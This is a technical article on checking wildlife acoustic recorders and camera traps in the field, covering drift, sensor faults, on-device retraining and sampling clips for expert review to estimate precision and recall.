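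Vegetation absorbs sound, so a distant call that scored above the threshold in winter may score below it in summer. Vegetation in front of a camera also hides animals and sets off false triggers. Machinery is often easier to recognise, because a generator or pump adds a steady noise that starts and stops at regular hours.

A change in how often events occur can look like model failure, because precision falls as events become rarer even if the detector works as before.

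The mix of species also changes, at some sites very quickly. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 cameras for at least six months each, mostly in periods of 30 days. For each pair of consecutive periods they calculated:

shift = sum over species of |share in one period − share in the next|

Half of the shift between two periods is the fraction of photographs that would have to show a different species for both periods to have the same mix. One camera had an average shift of 0.77, or about 39% of photographs, and another had 0.12, or about 6%. A model that confuses two particular species could therefore do well one month and badly the next without changing.

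A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't identify a new species that isn't on the list. It either labels the animal as another species or reports nothing. A confident wrong label is harder to notice than a missing report because the output looks normal.

### Ageing and faulty sensors

Field evidence on how microphones age is mostly descriptive. *Revealing the ecological content of long-duration audio-recordings of the environment* describes 13 months of stereo recording with microphones that had foam covers but no roof. The microphones deteriorated, most obviously after heavy rain. The researchers replaced one microphone on each recorder halfway through the year, and both microphones failed together only once, briefly.

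Having two microphones let them compare the left channel with the right. They tried to automate this comparison, using measures such as how often the sound wave crosses zero, but it worked only some of the time. In the end they listened to recordings at regular intervals and rejected the bad channel.

*Mitigating bias in long-term terrestrial ecoacoustic studies* (Jarrett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) says that a waterlogged microphone may have a very small range until it dries, often many hours after the rain stops. The recorder could therefore still be picking up very little during an afternoon that the weather record shows as dry. Ageing is more gradual, and as a microphone's own hiss increases, it loses the faintest calls first. *High microphone signal-to-noise ratio enhances acoustic sampling of wildlife* (Darras, 2020) links this noise directly to how well a microphone samples animals.

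Animals can damage recorders in ways that are hard to see from outside. Jarrett and colleagues mention invertebrates that nest in the housing or eat the wind shield. Software can also change a recording. The same gain setting produced different recording levels in two early versions of the AudioMoth's firmware.

Replacing a faulty recorder can look like a change in wildlife. Jarrett and colleagues attached an AudioMoth and another small recorder, a SongMeter Micro, to the same tree in the Pyrenees for 22 days. BirdNET produced 1,081 detections from the AudioMoth's recordings and 1,872 from the SongMeter's. The counts were 169 and 447 for European robins, but almost equal for short-toed treecreepers. Nobody checked the detections, so the SongMeter may have picked up more robins or caused more false alarms. In both cases, replacing the AudioMoth with the SongMeter would immediately raise robin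 detections to about 2.6 times their previous level. Jarrett and colleagues recommend running the old and new recorders side by side for a period, which would reveal the difference.

Camera faults usually leave visible signs. A dirty lens blurs every photograph in the same place, while a weak battery may dim the flash, so night photographs get darker and the camera seems to record fewer nocturnal animals.

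On any kind of device, a wrong clock can put the wrong date on an event, such as an elephant visit, or leave the device off when events happen. In a study described below, half of the gibbon calls fell between 5:57 and 6:57 a.m. A recorder set to run only for that hour would miss those calls if its clock were an hour out. A dawn chorus or sunrise at the wrong time in the files is one sign of a wrong clock.

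### The Gabon pilot

The smart cameras that Whytock and colleagues tried in Gabon show how much a system can lose through faults unrelated to its classifier. Each unit had an ordinary wildlife camera, about half a metre above the ground beside an elephant path, and a box in a nearby tree. When the camera took a photograph, it sent a radio signal to the box. This woke a small computer, which fetched the picture over Wi-Fi and labelled it "elephant", "human" or "other". The box then sent the label by satellite, and park staff received it as a WhatsApp message.

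The team tested five units for a total of 72 days at a research station, a village with farms and three places in the forest. The cameras took 814 photographs, and 588 of these led to a delivered alert. All 226 missing alerts came from two sites.

At Cayette, a forest fragment, the team mounted the box only 2 metres up, under dense canopy. It never connected to the satellite, so all 72 alerts were lost. Mounting the box at 4 metres or higher solved the problem.

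The other 154 alerts were lost at the Forest East site, where a fault in the charging circuit flattened the box's battery after 6 days of an 18-day test. The camera had its own batteries and kept taking photographs, but anyone waiting for messages would have been unable to tell whether the silence of the last 12 days meant a fault or an absence of animals.

Another camera produced so many false positives that the team moved it a short distance. This was a case of site shift, and moving the camera was probably quicker than retraining the model.

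Seventeen of the delivered alerts were for photographs with no timestamp, because someone had set up the camera incorrectly. Whytock and colleagues excluded these and compared the model's labels with an expert's on the remaining 571 photographs. For elephants, precision was 82% and recall was 86%.

The share of elephant photographs that led to a correct alert was therefore roughly:

588/814 × 0.86 = 0.72 × 0.86 = 0.62

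This 62% depends on two assumptions: that elephant photographs were as likely to get through as any others, and that the classifier would have recognised the same share of elephants in the photographs whose alerts were lost. Neither is certain, because those photographs came from particular places with their own light and background. The cameras kept the photographs, so the team could have checked both assumptions.

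The average also covers sites with very different results. Three sites delivered every alert, so their figure would be close to the classifier's 86%, while Cayette's was zero. The average is a share of photographs rather than elephants, and it leaves out elephants that walked past without triggering a camera, because nobody counted them.

Many alerts also came too late to protect a crop. The median delay was about 7 minutes, but only 296 alerts, covering 36% of all the photographs taken, arrived within 15 minutes. Multiplying that share by the same 86% suggests that about 31% of elephant photographs produced a correct and prompt alert. Alerts were slowest at the village, where farmers needed them most. The box there was badly placed, and half of its alerts took more than five hours.

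At 82% precision, nearly one elephant alert in five was false. The number of messages was also a problem, and Whytock and colleagues suggest sending one message per series of photographs, labelled with the species that appears most often in it.

### What a device can report cheaply

The boxes in Gabon measured their own temperature, humidity and power, but they sent these readings only with an alert. If a device sends a status message at a fixed time each day, a missing message points to a fault. At Forest East, a missing message would have suggested a fault on the box's seventh day. Its power readings might have given earlier warning, since a battery that isn't charging loses voltage each day.

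Single messages get lost, so one missing message does not justify a visit. If a sensor sends one message a day and one in ten is lost at random, three in a row will be lost only once in 1,000 times, so three days without a message would justify a visit. Numbering the messages lets the receiver count the lost ones when the connection returns.

A useful status message contains the battery voltage, the device's clock time, the free space on the card, the temperature and humidity inside the case, and the versions of the firmware and model. Even with a few counts and noise levels added, the message fits in well under 100 bytes, far less than a photograph.

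**Background noise.** The recorder can calculate the sound level in a few frequency bands and report, for each hour, the level that the sound exceeds 90% of the time. Brief events such as calls have little effect on this figure. If it rises at every recorder in a valley, the likely cause is wind, rain or machinery. A rise at a single recorder suggests a failing microphone or a new noise nearby, and an unusually low level suggests a blocked microphone.

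If a camera's triggers jump from 40 a day to 4,000 while its animal detections stay the same, something at the site, such as a branch moving in the sun, is probably setting it off. A count of zero is harder to interpret, especially at a quiet site, because it could mean either that no animals passed or that the camera failed. Having the camera also take a photograph at noon every day helps, because it shows that the camera can still take pictures. If there is a fixed post in the view, the photograph also shows whether the lens is clean, whether plants have grown in front of it and whether the camera has moved.

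Detections vary too much to show by themselves whether a recorder is working. In the gibbon study, the eight recorders picked up calls on an average of 86% of days. Reporting a fault after any day without a call would have produced about one false report a day across all eight. Comparing neighbouring recorders works better, because a quiet spell after rain affects them all.

Wildlife Acoustics' *Test the Acoustic Microphone* describes how a technician can check a microphone by fitting a calibrator over it. The calibrator plays a 1 kHz tone at 94 decibels, and an app displays the level the recorder measures. If the reading is lower than at installation, the microphone has lost sensitivity.

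This check needs a person on site, but a small loudspeaker in the housing could play a similar tone every night. A low reading could then also mean that the loudspeaker has aged, so somebody would still need to bring a calibrator on each visit. A 1 kHz tone is a poor test of a microphone's response at the much higher frequencies of bat calls, and Jarrett and colleagues recommend test sounds within the range of the target's calls. A loss of sensitivity weakens the call and the surrounding noise equally, so recall may not fall until the call gets close to the level of the microphone's own hiss.

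### Score histograms

A device can also count how many clips fall into each range of scores and send only the counts. The *population stability index*, a measure from credit scoring, compares two such histograms:

PSI = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose that in the first month 80% of clips had low scores, 15% had middling scores and 5% had high scores, and that the shares later became 60%, 25% and 15%. The three terms are:

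- low: (0.60 − 0.80) × ln(0.60/0.80) = 0.058
- middling: (0.25 − 0.15) × ln(0.25/0.15) = 0.051
- high: (0.15 − 0.05) × ln(0.15/0.05) = 0.110

Their sum is about 0.22. By a common convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change, so this result would deserve attention.

It would not show whether the model had got worse. Suppose that at first 5% of clips contained an event, and that 43% of those and 3% of the empty clips scored high. The high scores could then have tripled in either of two ways. More animals may have arrived, so that 30% of clips contain an event. Or the number of animals may be the same, while a new insect makes 13.5% of the empty clips score high. For 10,000 clips, the results would be:

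| | High-scoring clips | Of those, clips with an event | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 500 | 215 | 43% |
| More animals | 1,500 | 1,290 | 86% |
| A new insect | 1,500 | 215 | 14% |

The low and middle bins can also match, so the index is 0.22 in both cases. In one case the detections have become twice as reliable, and in the other most of them are now false. The only way to tell which has happened is for someone to listen to a sample of the clips and label them.

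The index can also miss a serious failure. If one clip in 1,000 contains an event and the model stops recognising events, the share of high scores might fall from 0.5% to 0.4%. The index would then be only about 0.0002, too small for anyone to notice. For rare events, a stable histogram is therefore almost no evidence that recall has not fallen.

Small samples cause the opposite problem. When nothing has changed, the index still averages about (number of bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of clips in the two periods. With ten bins and 100 independent clips in each period, this is 0.18, well above the limit for "stable". Outdoor clips aren't independent, because a single windy night can fill a whole bin. It is therefore better to compare whole weeks or the same month in different years.

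### Checking a gibbon detector over 18 months

In *Passive Acoustic Monitoring and Deep Learning Reveal a Lag From Rainfall*, Owens, Estrada and colleagues (2026) ran eight recorders in a Bornean forest for 18 months and used a neural network to find the "great calls" of female gibbons. The number of calls, 83,956 in total, varied with the seasons and peaked about 50 days after rain, possibly because rain affects when trees bear fruit. Part of that pattern could have been an error if the detector had made more false alarms in some months than in others, so they had to separate changes in the animals from changes in the detector.

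To check, they picked one random date in each month and looked at all 2,923 detections from those dates. They then tested whether precision depended on the month, the recorder or the hour.

Precision ranged from 72% at one recorder to 96% at another. It varied more by hour, with 98% of detections correct at 6 a.m. and 24% at 4 a.m. Owens and colleagues note that precision was lowest where real calls were fewest. They suggest that the detector makes false alarms at a fairly steady rate, which would lower precision wherever calls are rare.

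A steady rate doesn't fully explain the 4 a.m. result, however. The published confidence intervals imply roughly 77 false detections at 4 a.m. and 22 at 6 a.m., from the same number of recorded hours. A likely reason, which Owens and colleagues mention, is that male gibbons sing alone before the duets begin and the detector mistakes some of their songs for great calls. So false alarms probably did rise at that hour, although the rise affected only a small share of all detections.

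The evidence for differences between months is weaker than it may seem. Including the month significantly improved the statistical model, but no single month stood out and some of the estimates were very imprecise, so the researchers dropped month from the model. They sampled only one date per month, so they couldn't distinguish a rainy month from one with heavy rain on that date. Three or four shorter samples spread over each month would have tested this better with the same amount of listening.

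Precision also doesn't measure missed calls. To measure recall, Owens and colleagues used 522 calls that people had marked in 90 other sound files. The detector found 95% of the clear calls but only 41% of the very faint ones, so the surroundings can change recall even if the model and the gibbons stay the same. If a noisier season turned a fifth of all calls from clear to very faint, recall would fall by about 11 percentage points, and the gibbons would seem to be calling less.

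The seasonal pattern is still fairly convincing because it was similar in all three types of forest, whereas a failing microphone would have affected only one recorder.

### Retraining on the device

When the model really has become worse, a project can retrain it. WildFiT, built by Rastikerdar and Guan, retrains the model on the camera without human help. It relies on the background always being in the camera's view, while animals appear only occasionally.

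A device running WildFiT stores images of animals that were cut out of labelled photographs before installation. Once installed, it checks for two kinds of drift. It compares each new background with a recent one from about the same time of day, and after every 100 predictions it tests whether the mix of predicted species has changed. If it detects either kind, it pastes the stored animals onto current backgrounds and uses their labels to measure how many the model recognises. It retrains the model on similar pictures only if this accuracy has dropped.

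At one Serengeti location, WildFiT checked nearly 1,000 times in 37 days whether its model needed retraining, and retrained it seven times. Across 27 locations, its average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 74.7% for a model that WildFiT adapted once at installation and never updated.

Rastikerdar and Guan put the energy used over the 37 days at 11.2 watt-hours, which they compare to three AA batteries. That averages 13 milliwatts, far less than a small computer of this kind needs to stay on, so the figure holds only if the computer is off between photographs. They also replayed stored photographs instead of running the system outdoors.

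The built-in check can't detect every kind of change. It uses a fixed set of animals, so it can't show that the model fails on a new species. It would probably also miss a dirty lens, because the device would paste a sharp cut-out onto a smeared background, whereas real animals would be smeared too.

### Learning new species with Scout

*Scout* (Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan, 2026) updates a camera's classifier when new species appear. The camera runs a small classifier with a second output that estimates whether the animal is outside its current list of species. If that score is 0.5 or higher, the camera uploads the photograph to GPT-5, a large general model, which names the species. If the species is new, Scout downloads up to 250 photographs of it from the public collection iNaturalist, pastes the animals onto backgrounds from the camera's site, trains an updated classifier and sends it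 to the camera.

Scout was tested on stored photographs from 30 camera locations, ten in each of three regions. Every system started with the ten most common species in its region.

| Region | All species: best model with a fixed list | All species: Scout | New species: Scout | New species: GPT-5 on every photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serengeti | 70.4% | 76.6% | 55.5% | 65.1% |
| Nkhotakota, Malawi | 76.3% | 81.5% | 59.1% | 63.8% |
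| New Hampshire | 80.7% | 81.6% | 53.7% | 56.5% |

The models with fixed lists scored 0% on new species because they could only name species on their lists. Scout recognised more than half of the photographs of new species, and the camera used 59% to 71% less energy than if it had uploaded every photograph. In New Hampshire the overall gain was under one percentage point because new species were only a small share of the photographs.

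Scout was worst at discovering rare species, which may matter most to a survey. In New Hampshire, the new species it discovered appeared 20 times on average, while those it missed appeared three times. A rare species gives the camera few chances to detect something unfamiliar. A project looking for a particular rare animal is better off including it on the list from the start.

The test did not include lost connections, broken hardware or the effects of weather. Without a connection, Scout keeps working with its latest model but can't learn anything new.

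### When a model learns from its own errors

The simplest way to retrain a model in the field is to train it on its own labels for new photographs. If it labels every hyena "wild dog", retraining on those labels will make it more confident in the mistake, and a histogram of its scores might even look better afterwards.

Rastikerdar and Guan measured how labelling errors affect retraining in three collections. They gave two models similar numbers of photographs and the same retraining dates, but one learned from correct labels and the other from labels produced by the original model. Accuracy was 66%, 71% and 53% with correct labels and 55%, 58% and 39% with the model's labels, so the errors lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points. In the second collection, the same kind of model reached 70% without any retraining in a separate test, so retraining on the model's own labels was probably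 worse there than leaving it alone.

WildFiT avoids most of this risk because the species of each animal it pastes into its training pictures is already known. But it uses the model's recent predictions to set the number of pictures of each species. If the model starts to mistake zebras for wildebeest, the predictions will include too many wildebeest, and the device will train on more pictures of them. WildFiT limits this effect by adding a fixed number of extra pictures for every species.

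A wrong name from GPT-5 can do lasting damage in Scout, because Scout could then download 250 pictures of the wrong animal and train the camera's model on them. GPT-5 was wrong on 35% to 44% of the photographs of new species. Scout also chooses between candidate models using a test sequence based on its own past predictions, so its errors can affect that choice too. Having a person confirm each new species before Scout trains on it would take little time, since the list of new species at a site is short.

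Retraining can make a classifier worse even when the labels are correct. Jeon and colleagues retrained a large animal-recognition model, BioCLIP 2, on all the correctly labelled photographs a camera had collected so far, then tested it on photographs from the next period. In a sample of 20 cameras, retraining lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%, and accuracy fell at every camera. A major reason is that the two most common species make up about 71% of a typical camera's photographs, so the model learns to favour them. The accuracy figures give every species equal weight, so they show this failure more clearly than the share of photographs classified correctly would.

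Two changes helped when used together. One was to leave the original model's weights alone and train only a small set of additional ones. The other was to correct for common species during training by using this loss:

loss = −ln(n(y) × exp(z(y)) / sum over species c of n(c) × exp(z(c)))

Here y is the correct species, n is the number of training photographs of a species, and z is the model's output for that species. Because the counts n already favour common species, the outputs z don't need to, and the camera later uses only z. Average accuracy rose to 82.2%, but the retrained model was still worse than the original at five of the 20 cameras.

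Knowing when to retrain is also hard. Jeon and colleagues tried to predict whether an update would improve results in the next period, using the model's confidence and, separately, the features of its images. Neither method did noticeably better than guessing. Skipping updates altogether is risky. At eight cameras that ran for more than a year, models updated for only the first quarter of the periods averaged 73% afterwards, while those updated for the first three-quarters averaged 83%. Each model was tested only on the periods after its updates stopped, so part of the gap may be due to later periods being easier.

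A project should keep the old model when an update arrives. It can run both models on recent expert-labelled clips that neither was trained on, and install the new one only if it does better on the species that matter. It should also run both on a stored sample of older recordings. Jarrett and colleagues suggest keeping about 10% of recordings for this purpose if storing everything is impractical. If the new model finds 30% more robins than the old one in last year's recordings, a 30% rise in this year's count is probably due to the update.

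## Choosing which recordings experts should check

Experts must label some clips before anyone can recalibrate scores, compare an old model with a new one or find out why a score histogram has changed. A recorder that classifies three-second clips around the clock processes 28,800 a day, so an expert will hear only a tiny fraction of them. The method used to choose those clips determines what people can learn from them.

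Experts who check only a sample of the device's detections can estimate its precision but not its recall, because they never hear the events it missed. Suppose recorders at two sites each report 500 clips, and an expert confirms 450 of them in both cases. Precision is 90% at both sites, but recall is 98% at the first, where 460 clips contained an event, and 10% at the second, where 4,500 did.

### What each selection rule reveals

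| Clips to check | What they show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | Whether the species was there at all, and errors that a higher threshold won't remove | Precision looks too high |
| Scores near the threshold | What a small change in the threshold would gain or lose | They give neither overall precision nor recall |
| Random detections | Precision | They contain no misses |
| Random rejected clips | How many events the classifier missed | Most are empty, so the expert needs many |
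| Unusual clips | Faults, new species and unfamiliar noises | They don't show how common anything is |
| Random clips from every score band | Precision, recall and prevalence together | Each result needs weighting by the size of its band |

A random sample of detections comes mostly from the busiest sites and hours. If a recorder produces few detections and most of them are wrong, the sample can miss the problem. *Automated Sound Recognition Provides Insights into the Behavioral Ecology*, a study of the southern lapwing, reduced this risk by sampling each month separately. An expert checked at least 150 random detections in months with few detections and 2% of all detections in busy months.

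The researchers calculated the detector's other performance statistics from 26 recordings that each contained at least one correct detection. This leaves out every recording in which the detector missed all the calls, so any recall measured on those 26 is probably too high.

A similar problem affects *An acoustic detection dataset of birds (Aves) in montane forests*, which calculated precision and recall from 150 random detections of each type of sound. Such a sample can show how many real calls a stricter threshold would lose, but not how many the detector never picked up.

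### Estimating recall from rejected clips

Suppose a device classifies 10,000 clips and accepts 500 as containing an event. Experts check all 500 and confirm 450 (90%). They then check a random 300 of the 9,500 rejected clips and find an event in 6.

estimated missed clips = 9,500 × 6 / 300 = 190

estimated recall = 450 / (450 + 190) = 70%

This estimate is based on only six clips. The exact 95% interval for 6 out of 300 is about 0.74% to 4.3%, or 70 to 409 missed clips, so recall could be anywhere from about 52% to 87%.

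If the experts had found no events in the 300 clips, the same calculation would give a recall of 100%. But if 1% of the rejected clips contained an event, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time. So the classifier could still have missed about 95 clips with events, and its recall could be as low as 83%.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in searches of legal documents. In one of his examples, true recall is 25%, reviewers check 100 accepted and 100 rejected documents, and the recall estimates average 31%. On his figures, about one sample in twenty would contain no missed documents and give an estimated recall of 100%. He points out that people who evaluate their own system therefore have an incentive to check fewer documents.

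Webber also worked out how to divide a fixed number of checks between accepted and rejected items. Using about 20% on accepted items and 80% on rejected ones gave nearly the narrowest intervals for recall across the cases he tried, although it made precision less certain. In the example above, experts checked 500 accepted clips and 300 rejected ones. If they had checked 100 accepted and 700 rejected clips instead, and found events at the same rates, the interval for recall would have been about 59% to 81%. The interval for precision would have been 82% to 95%, which is good enough for many purposes.

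These intervals assume that the clips are independent, so the reviewer should note which ones belong to the same event.

The 70% also covers only clips that reached the classifier, and leaves out events that never set off the trigger.

A device that deletes the clips it rejects can still support this check if it saves a few of them at random. For example, saving each rejected clip with a probability of 1 in 32 would keep about 300 of the 9,500. Each saved clip found to contain an event would represent about 32 missed clips. The selection must be random because saving only the highest-scoring rejected clips would leave out events that the model failed to recognise at all.

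### Sampling by score band

Experts can find missed events faster by checking more of the rejected clips with fairly high scores, provided they weight the results afterwards:

missed clips = sum over bands of (clips in the band) × (events found / clips checked)

Suppose 150 of the 190 missed clips are among the 1,000 highest-scoring rejects, and the other 40 are among the remaining 8,500. A plain random sample of 300 rejects would estimate the total number of missed clips with a standard error of about 77. Randomly sampling 100 clips from the higher-scoring group and 200 from the lower would reduce the standard error to about 54. A plain random sample would need about 600 clips to match that.

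Navine, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *All Thresholds Barred*, extend this idea to all clips, including the accepted ones. They estimate the share of clips that contain a call without choosing a threshold. First they sort the clips by score and put the lowest half in one band, the next quarter in a second, the next eighth in a third and the top eighth in a fourth. An expert then checks 50 random clips from each band. If the expert found calls in 0, 1, 5 and 35 of them (invented figures), the estimate would be:

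0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.125 × 0.10 + 0.125 × 0.70 = 0.105

So about 1,050 of 10,000 clips would contain a call, and 875 of those would be in the top band. A threshold at the bottom of that band would have a recall of about 83% and a precision of 70%.

The lowest band needs care because it is so large. By the reasoning used earlier, if experts found no calls in 50 clips, there could still be up to about 290 missed clips among 5,000. The method of Navine and colleagues would put the upper limit at only about 60, because it assumes in advance that a band probably consists almost entirely of calls or has almost none. This assumption gave reliable intervals in their simulations, but a project that expects many faint calls should still check more than 50 of its lowest-scoring clips.

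In these simulations, four bands were enough for a reasonably good classifier, and beyond that, checking more clips per band helped more than adding bands. Navine and colleagues then tried the method on 17.5 hours of sound from Hawaii. For the 'amakihi, a small honeycreeper, 200 checks gave an estimate that 33% of clips contained its call, against 38% in a full set of labels. For the 'ōma'o, a thrush, the estimate was 20%, against about 16%. The 'ua'u, a rare petrel, called in 0.9% of clips, and the estimate matched the full labels after 800 checks.

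Applying the overall results to individual sites was less successful. At three sites with no 'amakihi, the simplest method estimated that 12% to 26% of clips contained one, because it treated a high-scoring clip as equally likely to contain the bird there as in the study as a whole. Wind caused a different problem with the petrel. Almost every clip from one windy mountain landed in the top band, whether or not it contained a call. When Navine and colleagues checked clips separately at two sites with 'amakihi, the estimates were much closer to the labelled figures, at 18% against 24% and 77% against 75%.

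Checking every site separately soon takes a lot of expert time. If 300 rejected clips are spread over 20 sites, each site gets 15, and even if none of those 15 contains an event, up to 18% of all the site's rejected clips still could. The combined results give a useful average across sites, but it takes several months of checks to show that few of an individual recorder's rejected clips contain events.

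### Checking whole hours for a nocturnal primate

Another way to measure recall is to label every event in randomly chosen stretches of sound. Martin, Nomenjanahary and colleagues (2026) did this for the Nosy Be sportive lemur in *Environmental and Temporal Effects on Vocal Activity in a Nocturnal Primate*. Instead of a trained classifier, they used an energy detector, which picks out any sound that rises far enough above the background within set limits of pitch and length.

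In 1,120 hours of recordings, the detector found 316,280 candidate calls. One analyst checked them all, and only 12,988, or 4%, were real. Nearly all the rest were insects. The analyst finished in just under 28 hours, checking about three candidates a second, because most could be judged from a spectrogram.

To estimate recall, the analyst also inspected ten random hours from each of six recorders and marked every call. The detector had found 38% of the calls in those 60 hours. The 28 hours of checking do not include this work.

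Recall was 51% for "ouah" calls but only 22% for "chuck" calls. Chucks made up 45% of the confirmed calls, but if the 60 sampled hours were typical, dividing each type's count by its recall suggests that chucks were about 65% of all calls. The same calculation gives a total of about 41,000 calls, while dividing the total count by the overall recall gives about 34,000. The totals differ because the mix of call types in the 60 hours was different from the mix in the full recordings.

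Checking whole hours lets the analyst hear each call in context, and the selection doesn't depend on the detector. However, these lemurs sometimes call in bouts of more than ten minutes, so sixty whole hours contain much less independent information than sixty hours of short clips from many nights.

The recall estimate also leaves out four recorders with few or no confirmed calls. Martin and colleagues excluded them because they had too little data for the study's main question, how weather and moonlight affect calling. Having experts check a few hours from those sites would be especially useful for judging the detector, because it would help show whether the lemurs were absent or the detector was missing them.

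### When the highest-scoring clips are enough

If a survey only needs to establish whether a species was present, the reviewer can stop at the first real call. *Classifier-guided listening* speeds this up by having the reviewer listen to the highest-scoring clips from each site and day.

Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, had listeners check only the highest-scoring clips for two birds in Pennsylvania. For the wood thrush, listeners heard the top clip from each of 10 days at 289 sites, which is at most 2,890 clips, or about four hours of sound. For the American woodcock, they heard the top five from each of 21 days at 192 sites, or up to 28 hours. The researchers skipped the listening for a third bird, the eastern whip-poor-will, because their classifier had made no false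 detections in a test, although its recall in that test was 35%.

A day without a confirmed clip counts as a "nondetection", but the bird may have been present and its song may have scored lower than five bursts of rain. Ecologists use repeated visits to estimate how often they miss a species that is present, and then how many sites it really occupies.

This correction can fail if the species is much easier to detect at some sites than at others. In one simulated landscape, birds occupied 80% of sites, but most sites were either very good or very poor places to hear them. The standard model estimated that 52% of sites were occupied after two visits and 64% after ten. A model that allowed detection to vary between sites was more accurate across the simulations, with an average error of 5% or less with five or more visits.

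Classifier-guided listening suits surveys of where a species lives, provided each site has many days of recordings. It can't be used to count calls or compare how often animals call, because the listener hears at most a few clips a day. It is also unsuitable for measuring the recall of a gunshot alarm, because each missed shot matters.

### Labels, thumbnails and photographs

When a device transmits its results, experts can check only what it sends until someone collects the memory card. Ground Control's *Preventing Poaching in Gabon with RockREMOTE IMT* gives a limit of 320 bytes for one short message on the Iridium satellite network, which is enough for a label but not for a photograph.

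The Gabon cameras sent only labels and sensor readings, at a running cost of about €22.50 a month. Whytock and colleagues suggest that users could also request particular images by sending a message to the device. A heavily compressed thumbnail would cost about two dollars to send, so all 814 photographs from the pilot would have cost about $1,600, and a random 50 about $100. A sample that included photographs labelled "other" could also have revealed missed elephants, if the thumbnails were clear enough.

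Where there is a mobile network, a device can send full photographs. TrailGuard AI, the camera described in *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers*, runs its model on four pictures after each trigger and sends the photographs if the model finds an animal or person of interest. The team put 12 of these cameras in the forest corridor between two Indian tiger reserves, Kanha and Pench, for 591 camera-nights in 2022. Eight of the cameras sent pictures of tigers from a total of 61 triggers, and the notifications arrived within 30 to 42 seconds.

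Seven more cameras ran in Dudhwa Tiger Reserve for about 705 camera-days, and three of them sent pictures of interest. One photographed the same group of poachers on two dates, the second time with a dead deer. The authorities identified the poachers from the pictures, which they could not have done from a "human" label alone.

A ranger can also see at once from a photograph whether an alert is correct. But the trial didn't measure how many tigers the system missed. The team calls the detector extremely accurate because its median score for tigers was 0.988, but that score is the model's own confidence, and the median excludes any tiger that scored too low to send.

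The cameras save untransmitted pictures to memory cards, so somebody could later collect the cards, look through 300 randomly chosen rejected triggers and estimate recall as in the example above.

### Saving unusual sounds

A classifier trained to recognise elephants and gunshots is not designed to detect chainsaws, so a recorder that relies on it may not save the sound of one. *Animal-Borne Adaptive Acoustic Monitoring* (2025) describes a recorder for animal collars that instead keeps sounds unlike those it has picked up recently.

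A small network turns each second of sound into 16 numbers, so that similar sounds get similar numbers. The recorder compares these numbers with a limited list of stored sound types. If the new sound is close to one or more entries, the recorder treats it as familiar and merges it with those entries by taking a weighted average. Otherwise, the recorder replaces the oldest entry with the new sound. It saves a whole clip if enough of the clip's one-second pieces are new.

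In simulations with six kinds of sound, one was eight times as common as each of the others. The recorder kept 80% to 85% of the rare sounds and only 3% to 10% of the common one. This could save a lot of power, since writing a second of sound to the card took about six times as much current as analysing it. This filtering has not been tested in the field, because the first collars, worn by caribou, an elephant and a bighorn sheep, recorded on a schedule.

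Checking unusual clips is a good way to discover a new species, a damaged microphone or an unexpected noise, but these clips give a distorted picture of how often each sound occurs. Suppose a site had 800 frog calls and 100 aircraft, and the recorder's filter for unusual sounds kept 5% of the frog calls and 80% of the aircraft. The memory card would then hold 40 frog calls and 80 aircraft. The filter could also start to discard gunshots if they were frequent. A project that uses such a filter should also save a small random sample of all sounds.

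### When experts are wrong or disagree

The recall calculation assumes that the expert's labels are correct, and small errors in labeling the rejected clips have a large effect. If the expert wrongly heard an event in 1% of the rejected clips that had none, the count for the 300 clips in the example would be about nine events instead of six, and estimated recall would fall from 70% to 61%. If the expert instead missed faint events, estimated recall would be too high.

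Experts sometimes miss species that a classifier detects. In the Munich study, Fairbairn and colleagues rechecked up to 50 random BirdNET detections for each species. All 14 song thrush detections were correct, although they had counted as false alarms because neither expert had listed the species. BirdNET also missed five of the 23 species that the experts had found when it used the strict settings that gave the best overall species list.

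Photographs can also be hard for experts to label. In *A framework for assessing reliability of observer annotations of aerial wildlife imagery*, several experts labeled birds in aerial photographs, and the researchers combined their labels by vote. Of 2,375 combined annotations, 132 (5.5%) ended in a tie between species, all of them ducks.

Voting also removed most of the rarer labels. Individual experts used the label "teal" 518 times, but only two birds were still labelled teal after the vote. The labels for ring-necked duck, redhead and ruddy duck were used 81 times in total, and none remained after the vote. Many of these labels were probably mistakes, but a vote would also remove the correct label from a rare duck that only one expert recognised. A project looking for rare species should keep the minority labels and have someone check those birds again.

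The usual way to measure disagreement is *blind double review*, in which two people label the same clips without seeing each other's answers. In *Capturing the songs of mice with an improved detection and classification method*, two experienced observers each sorted the first 100 calls in ten sound files into 15 types, without seeing the other's labels or the original ones. When reviewers are checking a device, they shouldn't see the model's score either. Mixing accepted and rejected clips in random order also helps, because someone who knows that a clip was rejected will expect to hear nothing.

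Overall agreement is a misleading measure when events are rare. Suppose two experts review 300 rejected clips. Both hear an event in the same four clips, and each also hears events in two clips that the other considers empty. They agree on 296 clips, or 99%, but on only half of the eight clips that either of them marked. Agreement on the marked clips matters much more for recall.

Having several people review the same recording shows how uncertain each sound is. In *Sound advice*, which measured how far away recorders can pick up sounds, five people independently reviewed every recording. The researchers analysed how many of the five detected each sound, rather than reducing it to a yes or no. Many projects don't have the resources for this. *Edge-Based Long-Term Automated Monitoring of Budgerigar Vocal Activity Using YAMNet* lists the lack of independent repeat labelling among its limitations.

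Reviewers sometimes disagree because they hear too little of the recording. A branch knocking in the wind is easier to recognise after several knocks than after one. *Deep in the Jungle* (2026), a study of chimpanzees on video, points out that people can use the frames before and after an animal disappears behind leaves, while a model that processes one frame at a time can't. Reviewers should therefore be able to play a few seconds on either side of a clip, but they should label whether the event is in the clip itself. Navine and colleagues found that the full labels could count a call split between two clips as present in both, while a reviewer who heard one short piece of it might mark that clip as empty.

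### Keeping audit clips out of training

Clips that the model got wrong are valuable for training, but a clip used for training can no longer provide a fair test. Adding every checked clip to the training data would therefore leave none for testing. In Hawaii, Navine and colleagues checked recordings that had not been used to train their classifier.

The simplest arrangement is to decide what each clip is for before anyone listens to it. Randomly chosen detections and rejects go into the audit sample. Clips near the threshold and unusual clips can go into the training set, where it doesn't matter that they are unrepresentative. As in the site test described earlier, clips from the same night at the same site should all go into either the audit sample or the training set.

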